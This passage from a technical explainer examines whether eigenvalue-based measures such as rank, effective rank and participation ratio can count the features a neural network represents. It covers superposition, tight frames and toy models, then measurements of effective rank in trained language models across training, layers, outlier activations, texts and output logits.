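It doesn't rule out more. Suppose $C$ has rank $m$, and pick any $n$ that is at least $m$. These steps build $n$ uncorrelated features with exactly that covariance:

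1. Take the square root $C^{1/2}$, which has the same eigenvectors as $C$ and the square roots of its eigenvalues. Multiplying $C^{1/2}$ by itself gives $C$.
2. Take the first $m$ rows of any $n$ by $n$ rotation matrix and call the result $U$. Its rows have length one and are perpendicular, so $UU^\top = I$.
3. Let $W = C^{1/2}U$ and use its $n$ columns as the feature directions.
4. Make the feature values uncorrelated with variance 1, so that $\Sigma_f = I$.

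The covariance of the activations is then

$$WW^\top = C^{1/2}\,UU^\top\,C^{1/2} = C.$$

For almost every rotation, no column of $W$ is zero, so all $n$ features contribute to the activations. If $C$ has a lower rank $r$, the same construction works for any $n \ge r$ inside the $r$ dimensions in which the activations vary.

So if there is no noise and the additive model holds, the rank is a lower bound on the number of features, but not an upper bound. The lower bound can fail if either condition is not met. Noise in every direction raises the rank to $m$ however few features there are, and the single angle with five harmonics, which doesn't fit the additive model, had ten non-zero eigenvalues.

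In factor analysis, many sets of $n$ directions can already fit one covariance, and in this construction $n$ can vary as well. The soft counts, gap rules and noise edge are all computed from the eigenvalues, so each gives the same answer for every $n$ that fits. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even when $C$ is known exactly.

The construction sets only the variances and correlations of the feature values, so the features can be the rare on-off properties that interpretability researchers expect in language models. The problem is worse if the values are Gaussian, because a sum of independent Gaussian features is also Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine its whole distribution. Layers with $m$ and $10m$ such features could produce activations with the same distribution, and no method that uses only the activations could distinguish them. Rare features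 are far from Gaussian, so statistics beyond the covariance, such as the fourth moments, contain information about them.

### Two, three or five features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has $m = 2$. Two features along perpendicular axes, each with variance 1.5, give the covariance $1.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Now take three features with variance 1, along directions 120° apart:

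$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The variance along the first axis is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1.5$, and along the second it is $0 + \tfrac34 + \tfrac34 = 1.5$. The covariance between the axes is $0 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} = 0$, so the covariance matrix is again $1.5\,I$.

Five features in a pentagon also work. For three or more evenly spaced unit directions in a plane, the squared cosines add up to $n/2$, so do the squared sines, and the cross terms cancel. This gives

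$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i w_i^\top = \frac n2\, I.$$

With a variance of 0.6 each, the five features have covariance $0.6 \times 2.5\,I = 1.5\,I$. A thousand features with a variance of 0.003 each would have the same covariance. In every case the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 1.5, and the exact rank, the effective rank and the participation ratio are all 2. The number of features can't be determined from the eigenvectors either, because the variance is the same in every direction and any two perpendicular directions can be chosen as eigenvectors.

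The activations themselves can look very different. If the features are rare, most inputs that activate any feature activate only one, and a scatter plot would show two, three or five spokes leading out from the origin. You could count the spokes by eye, but the covariance doesn't preserve this information.

Each of these sets of directions is a tight frame, meaning that the outer products $w_i w_i^\top$ sum to a multiple $A$ of the identity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out that tight frames make it easy to rebuild a vector from its inner products with the frame vectors. The formula is $x = \frac1A\sum_i (x \cdot w_i)\,w_i$, which differs from the one for perpendicular axes only by the factor $1/A$.

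Tight frames also keep interference low. When feature directions overlap, a readout along one of them picks up some of the others, and the squared inner products measure how much. Shi and colleagues show that for $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m},$$

with equality only for a tight frame. The reason is that the $m$ eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ add up to $n$, while their squares add up to $n$ plus the total squared overlap. For a fixed sum, the squares are smallest when all the eigenvalues equal $n/m$. The pentagon reaches the minimum, which is 7.5.

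Having more features than dimensions makes it hard to count features from eigenvalues. If the $n$ features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the participation ratio is $n^2$ divided by the sum of $n$ and the total overlap, so it equals $n$ when no features overlap. When $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions $m$, the arrangement with the least total overlap gives a participation ratio of exactly $m$ and makes all the eigenvalues equal.

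### What would rescue the count

Some extra knowledge makes $n$ recoverable. If all the feature directions have length one and all the features are uncorrelated with a known variance $v$, each feature adds $v$ to the total variance, so

$$n = \frac{\operatorname{tr} C}{v}.$$

In the plane, the trace is 3. Dividing by 1.5, 1 and 0.6 gives two, three and five features, as it should.

The lengths of the feature directions and the variances of the feature values are both hard to determine. Doubling a feature direction and halving the feature's values leaves the activations unchanged, so "length one" is a convention unless something else fixes the scale of the values. Even if the values are always 0 or 1, their variance depends on how often the feature is active. Assuming that each feature is active on one input in 100 when the truth is one in 1,000 gives about a tenth of the correct count. In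 a trained network, these frequencies are unknown and presumably differ by orders of magnitude. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction also adds $m\sigma^2$ to the trace.

In toy models, where the researcher supplies the features, the idea works well. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of features a small network has learned by summing the squares of the entries of $W$, which gives the trace of $WW^\top$. This sum approximates the count because the direction of a learned feature has length about one, while that of an ignored feature has length about zero. Bereska and colleagues use the sum, divided by the width, as a baseline for their own measure. They object that computing the sum requires the true map from features to neurons, and that multiplying the weights by a constant changes the result.

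It would also help to know that the directions are random. The squared cosine between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so for equal variances the participation ratio is about

$$\frac{mn}{m+n-1}.$$

A layer of width 100 with 1,000 features then has a ratio of 91, and the analyst can solve for $n$. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the ratio. A ratio of 90 would imply 891 features, and a ratio of 92 about 1,140. There is also no reason to expect training to leave the directions random. If it arranges them in a tight frame, the ratio is 100 for any number of features of 100 or more.

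### Why networks store extra features

Representing more features than dimensions does not increase the total $R^2$ that linear readouts can achieve. For uncorrelated features with variances $v_i$ and no noise, the best linear readout of feature $i$ has an $R^2$ of $v_i\, w_i^\top C^{+} w_i$, where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$. Since $\sum_i v_i w_i w_i^\top = C$, these values add up to the trace of $C^{+}C$, which is the rank of $C$. The total is therefore at most $m$ for a layer of width $m$, however rare the features are. For example, five features in two dimensions can have an average $R^2$ of at most 0.4.

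The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show what a nonlinear readout changes. Each of $n$ feature values is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses them to $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by a chosen importance. Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features along perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, at any level of sparsity. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms,

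$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - |w_i|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term rewards the network for representing features and the second penalises every overlap.

The ReLU removes part of the penalty. The three directions at 120° have pairwise inner products of $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with value $t > 0$, the readout is $(t, -t/2, -t/2)$ before the ReLU and $(t, 0, 0)$ after it, which is exactly right. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show when this fails. If all three features are active with equal values, $h$ is zero, just as it is when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

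Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the three features is active independently on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs and two or more on only 0.7%. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and find that, as $S$ approaches 1, the terms for inputs with at most one active feature dominate. On those inputs, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss. The pentagon also has positive overlaps, with a cosine of 0.31 between neighbours, so the network learns a slightly negative bias to suppress their effect and lengthens the feature directions to compensate for the bias.

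For two on-off features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues compare giving the whole dimension to one feature, for a total squared error of $p$, with placing the two in opposite directions, for $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension gives the smaller error if $p$ is below one half. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance along with the sparsity. They found regions where the network did not represent that feature, where the two features shared the dimension, and where the second feature had the dimension to itself. The best arrangement changed abruptly at the borders between these regions.

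Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain which features a network represents. They treat the $m$ dimensions as a fixed capacity that training divides among the features. Features that matter enough get a dimension to themselves, and those that matter too little get none. The rest share dimensions, and training divides the capacity so that giving any of them slightly more would reduce the loss by the same amount. In their model, which squares its activations instead of using a ReLU, sharing is optimal only for features with a high enough fourth moment, which sparse features tend to have.

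The number of features a network represents can far exceed any count of eigenvalues. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network with eight dimensions on 32 features with steadily declining importance and 95% sparsity. The network represented 22 of them, although its activation covariance had at most eight non-zero eigenvalues.

Rare features can also overlap because they have had too little training, even when the network has enough dimensions for all of them. In another of Bal's experiments, networks had 20 dimensions for 20 features, each absent 99% of the time. After 1,500 training steps, about 82% of the features still overlapped with others, but after 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension.

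### The shapes that form

When all features are equally important and equally rare, their directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 features in 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Over a wide range of levels, the networks stored two features per dimension, as pairs of opposite directions. At other levels, they found triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). Larger arrangements often consist of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, such as a triangle in a plane and a pair along the axis perpendicular to it.

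| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ | Per-feature dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

The eigenvalues in the table are for directions of length one, in a tight frame.

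A small change in the data can alter the number of features a network represents without altering the rank of its activation covariance. With five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the network arranges the feature directions in a pentagon. Making one feature rarer distorts the pentagon. When that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network abruptly drops it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs. The covariance still has two nonzero eigenvalues, although the network now represents four features instead of five.

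These shapes may not appear in large networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect they are partly a quirk of the toy model. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, the features that share dimensions form one large, less regular block.

Toy networks tend to store features that switch on together along nearly perpendicular directions, which offers some hope for eigenvalue counts. Elhage and colleagues found this even in a network of width ten with two such groups of ten features, where directions from different groups had to overlap. They suggest that principal component analysis might be justified on a narrow set of inputs, even in a network with superposition. In their example, inputs with only the first group active would give a count of ten, as would inputs with only the second.

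Adding the two counts gives the correct total of 20, but only because we know that the two groups share no features. If both sets of inputs activated the same ten features, the counts would also be ten and ten. Comparing the dimensions that the two sets of inputs use wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both groups fill the same ten dimensions.

### When the feature directions are known

In a toy model, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights $W$. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies these directions through the frame operator, $F = WW^\top$. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance $v$, the activation covariance is $vF$, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors and proportional eigenvalues.

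Ivanov and colleagues favour the frame operator $F$ over the $n$ by $n$ matrix of inner products, $W^\top W$, because renumbering the features scrambles the entries of $W^\top W$ but leaves $F$ unchanged. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. But multiplying $W$ on the right by any $n$ by $n$ rotation also leaves $F$ unchanged, and this usually changes the feature directions completely. The spectrum of $F$ is therefore as ambiguous as that of the covariance, and any further information has to come from the individual columns of $W$.

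Per-feature dimensionality uses those columns. It compares a direction's overlap with itself to its overlap with all the directions, itself included:

$$D_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature with no overlaps scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity capacity and, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, interpret it as the squared correlation between the feature's value and a readout along the feature's direction.

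The scores of all the features add up to no more than the rank of $W$. Ivanov and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that the denominator equals $w_i^\top F w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|w_i|^4 \le \left(w_i^\top F w_i\right)\left(w_i^\top F^{+} w_i\right),$$

so $D_i \le w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$. The right-hand side is the $R^2$ of the best linear readout, and those values add up to the rank. Adding up the scores therefore recovers the number of dimensions in use, not the number of features. In the planar example the sums are $2 \times 1$, $3 \times \tfrac23$ and $5 \times \tfrac25$, all equal to 2.

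Toy networks come close to this limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them on 1,024 equally important features, with widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99%, and the scores added up to approximately the width. They also prove that if the sum is exactly the width, every feature direction is an eigenvector of $F$, because Cauchy–Schwarz must hold with equality for each feature. Features with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, and features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame for the subspace they span.

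They illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If the feature directions have unit length, multiplying an eigenvalue by the number of dimensions that share it gives the number of features in that group, which is $2 \times 1 = 2$ for the pair and $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ for the triangle.

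This applies the trace formula to each group separately, so it has the same requirements. Three perpendicular features with variances 2, 1.5 and 1.5 would produce the same spectrum. A gap rule would also give the wrong count, since the only drop comes after the first eigenvalue and separates the coin from the hand game rather than signal from noise. Equal eigenvalues don't always mean a single shape. Two triangles in perpendicular planes give an eigenvalue of 1.5 four times, and so does every other tight frame of six unit directions in four dimensions.

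The trained networks only approach the ideal case that the theorem describes. At high sparsity, the sum fell slightly short of the width, and some feature directions spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues checked only in toy models that networks use up their dimensions in this way.

Per-feature dimensionality can give a high score to a feature of negligible length. With directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,10^{-6})$, all three features score 1 because none of them overlap. But if the features have equal variance, the third contributes only a trillionth as much variance to the activations as each of the others. The formula is undefined for a direction of length zero. Scherlis and colleagues assign such a direction a score of 0, because the score tends to 0 as a direction shrinks towards zero in almost any way. The exception is a direction that stays exactly perpendicular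 to all the others as it shrinks, which keeps a score of 1.

Bal also warns of this blind spot, but the example depends on a different formula, with $|w_i|^2$ in the numerator instead of $|w_i|^4$. For the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$, Bal's formula gives the third feature a score of 1, whereas the original gives about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The same difference probably affects what Bal describes as a new regime of "diffuse sharing", in which 160 features in 20 dimensions scored only about 0.08 each despite having squared lengths of about 1.4. The original formula would give about 0.11, which is close to the maximum possible average of $20/160 = 0.125$, so this would be an ordinary, nearly full layer. Bal's advice to check the lengths alongside the scores is still sound.

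The arrangement of feature directions also affects comparisons between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied standard similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when the similarities between inputs are the same in both networks. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, they prove that the score depends on the two networks' $W^\top W$ matrices. If two layers of width 100 represent the same 1,000 features along independent random directions, their formula gives a similarity of only about 0.09, so the networks look almost unrelated despite sharing every feature. In their simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. Different feature sets can also give the same covariance.

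### Is there a test for superposition?

Elhage and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with a list of open questions, the first of which was "Is there a statistical test for catching superposition?" In 2026, Shi and colleagues asked whether it is possible to certify from activations alone that a layer holds more features than dimensions. They concluded that the question has no definite answer until someone specifies a list of features, a tolerance for error and a class of decoders.

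The list matters because the activations don't determine what counts as a feature. Suppose a layer of width two represents two independent features, and we add their sum to the list as a third. A linear decoder can recover all three exactly. If we also give the sum its own direction, overlapping with the other two, the set meets Prieto and colleagues' two conditions for superposition. Few people would accept this as more features than dimensions, so the list needs some justification beyond the fact that a decoder can read everything on it.

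Whether a network counts as representing more features than dimensions can depend on the decoder. Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder meets the tolerance, from non-linear superposition, where only a more flexible one does. For uncorrelated features, the limit on total $R^2$ allows a linear decoder with a tolerance of 5% to recover at most $m/0.95$ features, barely more than the width $m$. But a ReLU decoder can recover two rare features from a single dimension.

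The tolerance has to specify how to measure the error as well as how much to allow. If an on-off feature is active on one input in 10,000, a readout with an error of 0.05 on every input still separates "on" from "off" perfectly, but its $R^2$ is about −24 because the feature's variance is so small. This is why Garg, Kleinberg and Peng could prove that one linear map can read exponentially many sparse features to within a fixed absolute error, even though the $R^2$ values add up to at most $m$.

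Given these three choices, Shi and colleagues propose measuring the packing degree. This is the largest number of overlapping features on the list that one decoder can recover within the tolerance, divided by the layer's width. A value above one means that the layer holds more of the listed features than it has dimensions. In the example of two rare on-off features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below one half.

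It is easier to show that the packing degree exceeds one than to show that it doesn't, because a single decoder that recovers enough features is sufficient. Ruling this out requires a proof that no decoder in the class can recover enough features, and even that proof wouldn't cover features missing from the list. Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any trained network in the work they surveyed.

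## Spectra of trained language models

Counting eigenvalues cannot give the number of features in a layer that has more features than dimensions. Effective rank could still be informative if it tracked what a model represents. Researchers have measured it in many language models, across training stages, layers and texts. It changes with training, but also with a few outlier tokens, the choice of text and settings such as the batch size.

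### Effective rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They used checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model, recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage, and computed the effective rank of the covariance.

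The effective rank collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still being raised, and checkpoints from this period produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase, and fell again in a compression-seeking phase. The training loss, by contrast, fell almost steadily. The effective rank followed the same pattern in earlier layers, on other texts, and with different numbers and lengths of passages.

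Late in the entropy-seeking phase, the models' predictions most closely matched simple statistics of their training data, namely which token most often followed the last few. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, came while the effective rank was falling.

Over the checkpoints of six models, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89. If effective rank tracked the number of features, the models would have been losing features while they learned to answer more questions. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, so the very small p-values overstate the strength of this evidence, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. But the measurements contradict the simple rule that more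 capable checkpoints have a higher effective rank.

An experiment with a small linear classifier suggests why effective rank can fall while a model learns to make more distinctions. Li and colleagues trained the classifier with the same loss function as a language model, on classes of unequal frequency, with fewer dimensions than classes. It separated the common classes first, and its effective rank rose as it became more confident about them. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had no spare dimensions, so it reused the ones it had, mostly the dominant one, because large singular values grow fastest. This lowered the effective rank. The rank did not fall when the classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions. Language models meet neither condition, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width.

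### After pretraining

Developers then train the model further to make it useful. Li and colleagues examined Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained in three such stages. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. It rose again during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program confirms are correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

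The fall in effective rank coincided with a narrower range of answers. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore. That is plausible, but exploration concerns the variety of a model's answers, and a model can make some answers less likely without losing any of the features behind them.

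### High variance and usefulness

To find out where in the spectrum the useful information was, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and again after keeping only those directions. SciQ has four options per question, so guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
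|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

The model could answer the questions without the ten directions of highest variance, and it could not answer them with those ten alone. With just the top 50, it scored slightly above guessing. Keeping the first few large eigenvalues and treating the rest as noise would therefore have discarded nearly everything the model needed for this task.

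The comparison is uneven, because one test removes ten of OLMo-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions and the other removes all but ten. The result shows that variance is a poor guide to usefulness, and that the information for this task is spread over many directions or stored redundantly. It doesn't show that high-variance directions are *less* useful than others, because ten random directions might also do little harm when removed and be useless on their own.

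Li and colleagues take the result as support for measures that use the whole spectrum, such as effective rank, over those that use only the top few eigenvalues. But effective rank depends on variance too, so removing the largest feature from the earlier ten-feature layer *raises* it from 1.59 to 9.

The small end of the spectrum can matter in weight matrices too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) ranked the singular values of each weight matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest values did the most damage. In the up- and down-projections, the two matrices of each feedforward layer, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

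Staats and colleagues explain this using the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Before training, the singular values of a random non-square matrix are all well above zero, so a value below the lower edge suggests that training has weakened the corresponding direction. They found that the singular vectors beyond either edge tended to line up with eigenvectors of the activation covariance. In one layer of BERT, with 768 dimensions, the best match had a cosine above 0.5, whereas a random direction's best match would be about 0.12. Rules that count only the values above the upper edge miss the learned structure below the lower edge.

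The importance of the small values also depended on when they were removed. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning. A component that a test finds unimportant at one stage of training may therefore matter at another.

### Does effective rank predict performance?

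Li and colleagues compared checkpoints within a training run. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) instead trained 108 small OLMo-style models, systematically varying the settings. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

They looked mainly at the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token and one column per activation dimension, so its rank can't exceed the model's width, however large the vocabulary is. They computed effective rank from the matrix's singular values and divided it by the maximum possible, so their figures are not comparable with those Li and colleagues reported for activations.

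Models with a higher effective rank generally predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models, those with nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Some models with a high effective rank did poorly, usually because they had trained on few tokens with large batches. Effective rank also did not reliably predict how well a model would learn from fine-tuning on code.

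Training settings explain much of this. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank but did not always improve performance. Lower weight decay substantially reduced effective rank, with inconsistent effects on performance. Two models can therefore differ in effective rank because they were trained differently. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing effective ranks only between models with matched training settings.

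The small model Pythia-14M gets worse near the end of its training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply, and earlier researchers blamed the drop. Experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues also weaken this explanation. An OLMo-style model of the same size, trained on the same data, showed neither the drop nor the decline. Another version, trained on fewer tokens with smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank and still didn't get worse.

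The effective rank of last-layer activations was no better as a predictor. It varied little between training settings and didn't account for the differences in performance. This is not a contradiction of Li and colleagues, who measured changes over time in much larger models. (Kulkarni and colleagues cite that work as linking *low* effective rank to memorised word sequences and high effective rank to generalisation, which is the reverse of what it reports.)

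### From layer to layer

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the stream's effective rank at every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 16 million tokens of mixed text. The effective rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and stayed about level through the middle three fifths, except in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it dipped by about 80 dimensions. In the last fifth, the layers' additions became much larger but varied along fewer directions.

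Lombardo and colleagues also trained a linear map for each layer to predict the token the model would eventually output. The maps' top prediction was correct about 30% of the time at the first layer and about 56% of the time by the end of the middle layers. So information about the next token became much easier to extract with a linear map, while the effective rank barely changed.

Other measurements give different profiles. *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration* (2026) reports that effective rank grows with depth in three models, though it stays far below the width at every layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports a profile that dips sharply in the middle layers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each analysis handles a few enormous activations. *Gated Subspace Inference*, for example, measured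 activations after a normalisation step that puts all tokens on a similar scale.

### A few very large coordinates

In trained transformers, a few activation coordinates can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input. That position is usually the first, which often holds a special beginning-of-text token. Many attention heads put most of their attention on this token when their output would not be useful, a pattern called an attention sink.

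One such token can determine the spectrum of a whole text. Let $x_0$ be its activation vector, $M$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. Without centring, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to the largest value that $\sum_i (x_i \cdot u)^2$ can take for any direction $u$ of length one. Choosing $u$ along $x_0$ gives $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the other tokens' squared length that lies along $x_0$. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is therefore at least

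$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

Suppose 512 tokens have perpendicular activation vectors of length one, so their effective rank is 512. Adding one more token, whose vector is perpendicular to the rest and 1,000 times as long, puts 99.95% of the total squared length in the new direction and lowers the effective rank to 1.008. Centring removes only 1/513 of the squared length in that direction, because only one token in 513 has the large value and the mean is therefore small.

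Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first feedforward layer adds to the beginning-of-text token, which stopped the massive activation from forming. The entropy of the spectrum (the logarithm of the effective rank) then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared. In models where massive activations form in several stages, such as Pythia 410M, removing one stage partly reduced the drop in entropy, and removing all of them eliminated it.

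The paper labels its entropy values both as bits and as normalised entropy, and the change in effective rank depends on which is correct. If they are bits, the effective rank rose from about 1.01 to about 1.4. If they are fractions of the maximum entropy, it rose from 1.1 to between 6 and 10 for a text of 100 tokens.

Comparisons between models show the same effect. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B had activations as large as 8,000, and one or two components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in its middle layers. Models without such large values needed hundreds of components at every depth. Qwen2.5-1.5B's low component count is a poor estimate of how many features it represents. The paper did not find large values in Llama 3 8B, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did, perhaps because the two analyses covered different tokens.

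An analyst can leave the first token out of the covariance without changing the model. This may not remove every outlier, because *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds outliers on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops. The outliers occupy a few fixed coordinates and persist from the early layers to the middle ones.

Dropping whole coordinates is riskier because some of them help the model predict words. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs, not just for particular tokens. These coordinates make frequent words more likely, and the remaining coordinates counteract them when a frequent word would be wrong. They may matter little for choosing among four answers to a science question, which could partly explain why Li and colleagues could remove the top directions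 with so little loss in performance.

### The same model on different texts

Even with outliers under control, the effective rank depends on both the model and the texts used to measure it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the participation ratio of a part of the residual stream closely tied to the model's predictions. It was about 4 on one set of prompts and about 14 on another. On the first set, it ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 across eight base models and didn't grow systematically with width, even between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

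A feature count that does not change with model width could be a good sign, if it means that the count depends on what the model represents rather than on how many dimensions it has. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial process with known hidden states, which made it possible to work out what an ideal predictor would have to track. The effective rank depended on the process and was nearly the same at widths of 60, 120 and 240. But those models had a small, fixed set of quantities to represent. Large language models may use extra width for rare features, which would hardly change the participation ratio.

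Fine-tuning provides a clearer demonstration. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model of width 1,024, to forecast time series. They averaged the effective rank over the model's 28 layers, leaving out the first token to avoid the attention sink.

| Model and input | Before training on time series | After |
|---|---|---|
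| Pretrained model, text | about 165 | about 25 |
| Pretrained model, time series | about 50 | about 27 |
| Randomly initialised model, time series | about 440 | about 10 |

Before any fine-tuning, the same weights gave values of about 165 on text and 50 on time series. At best, each value reflects the features that vary over that kind of input, not the number of features in the model.

When the effective rank on text fell from 165 to 25, the model also became much worse at predicting text. Roger and colleagues interpret the fall as forgetting. But its size can't be converted into a number of lost features, because the model may have stopped computing some features or may still compute them with much less variance, and the effective rank would be similar in either case.

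The average also obscures differences between layers, because on time series the effective rank of the pretrained model fell in the early and late layers but rose in many of the middle ones. The highest figure in the table, 440, is for a network that had not learned anything.

### The rank of the output logits

One can also look for low-dimensional structure in a model's outputs. Suppose a table contains the model's logits, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each row is the unembedding matrix applied to one activation vector of width $m$, so the rank of the table is at most $m$, even with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used it to infer the widths of commercial language models from their outputs alone. With enough varied contexts, the rank usually equals the width, so a model of the same width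 with ten times as many features would usually give the same rank.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended the table to longer continuations. Each row is the beginning of a text, called a history. Each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with a token that might follow it. The entry is the token's logit after the model reads the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

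Low-rank tables approximated the whole table well, even though its rank could be far above $m$. The softmax bottleneck limits the rank only for each future separately, and each future leads to a different activation vector. For OLMo-7B, the $i$th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-0.536}$, and this exponent stayed about the same as the table grew. The singular values decayed more slowly, as $i^{-0.374}$, for an untrained OLMo-1B with the same kind of bottleneck, so the model learns this structure during training.

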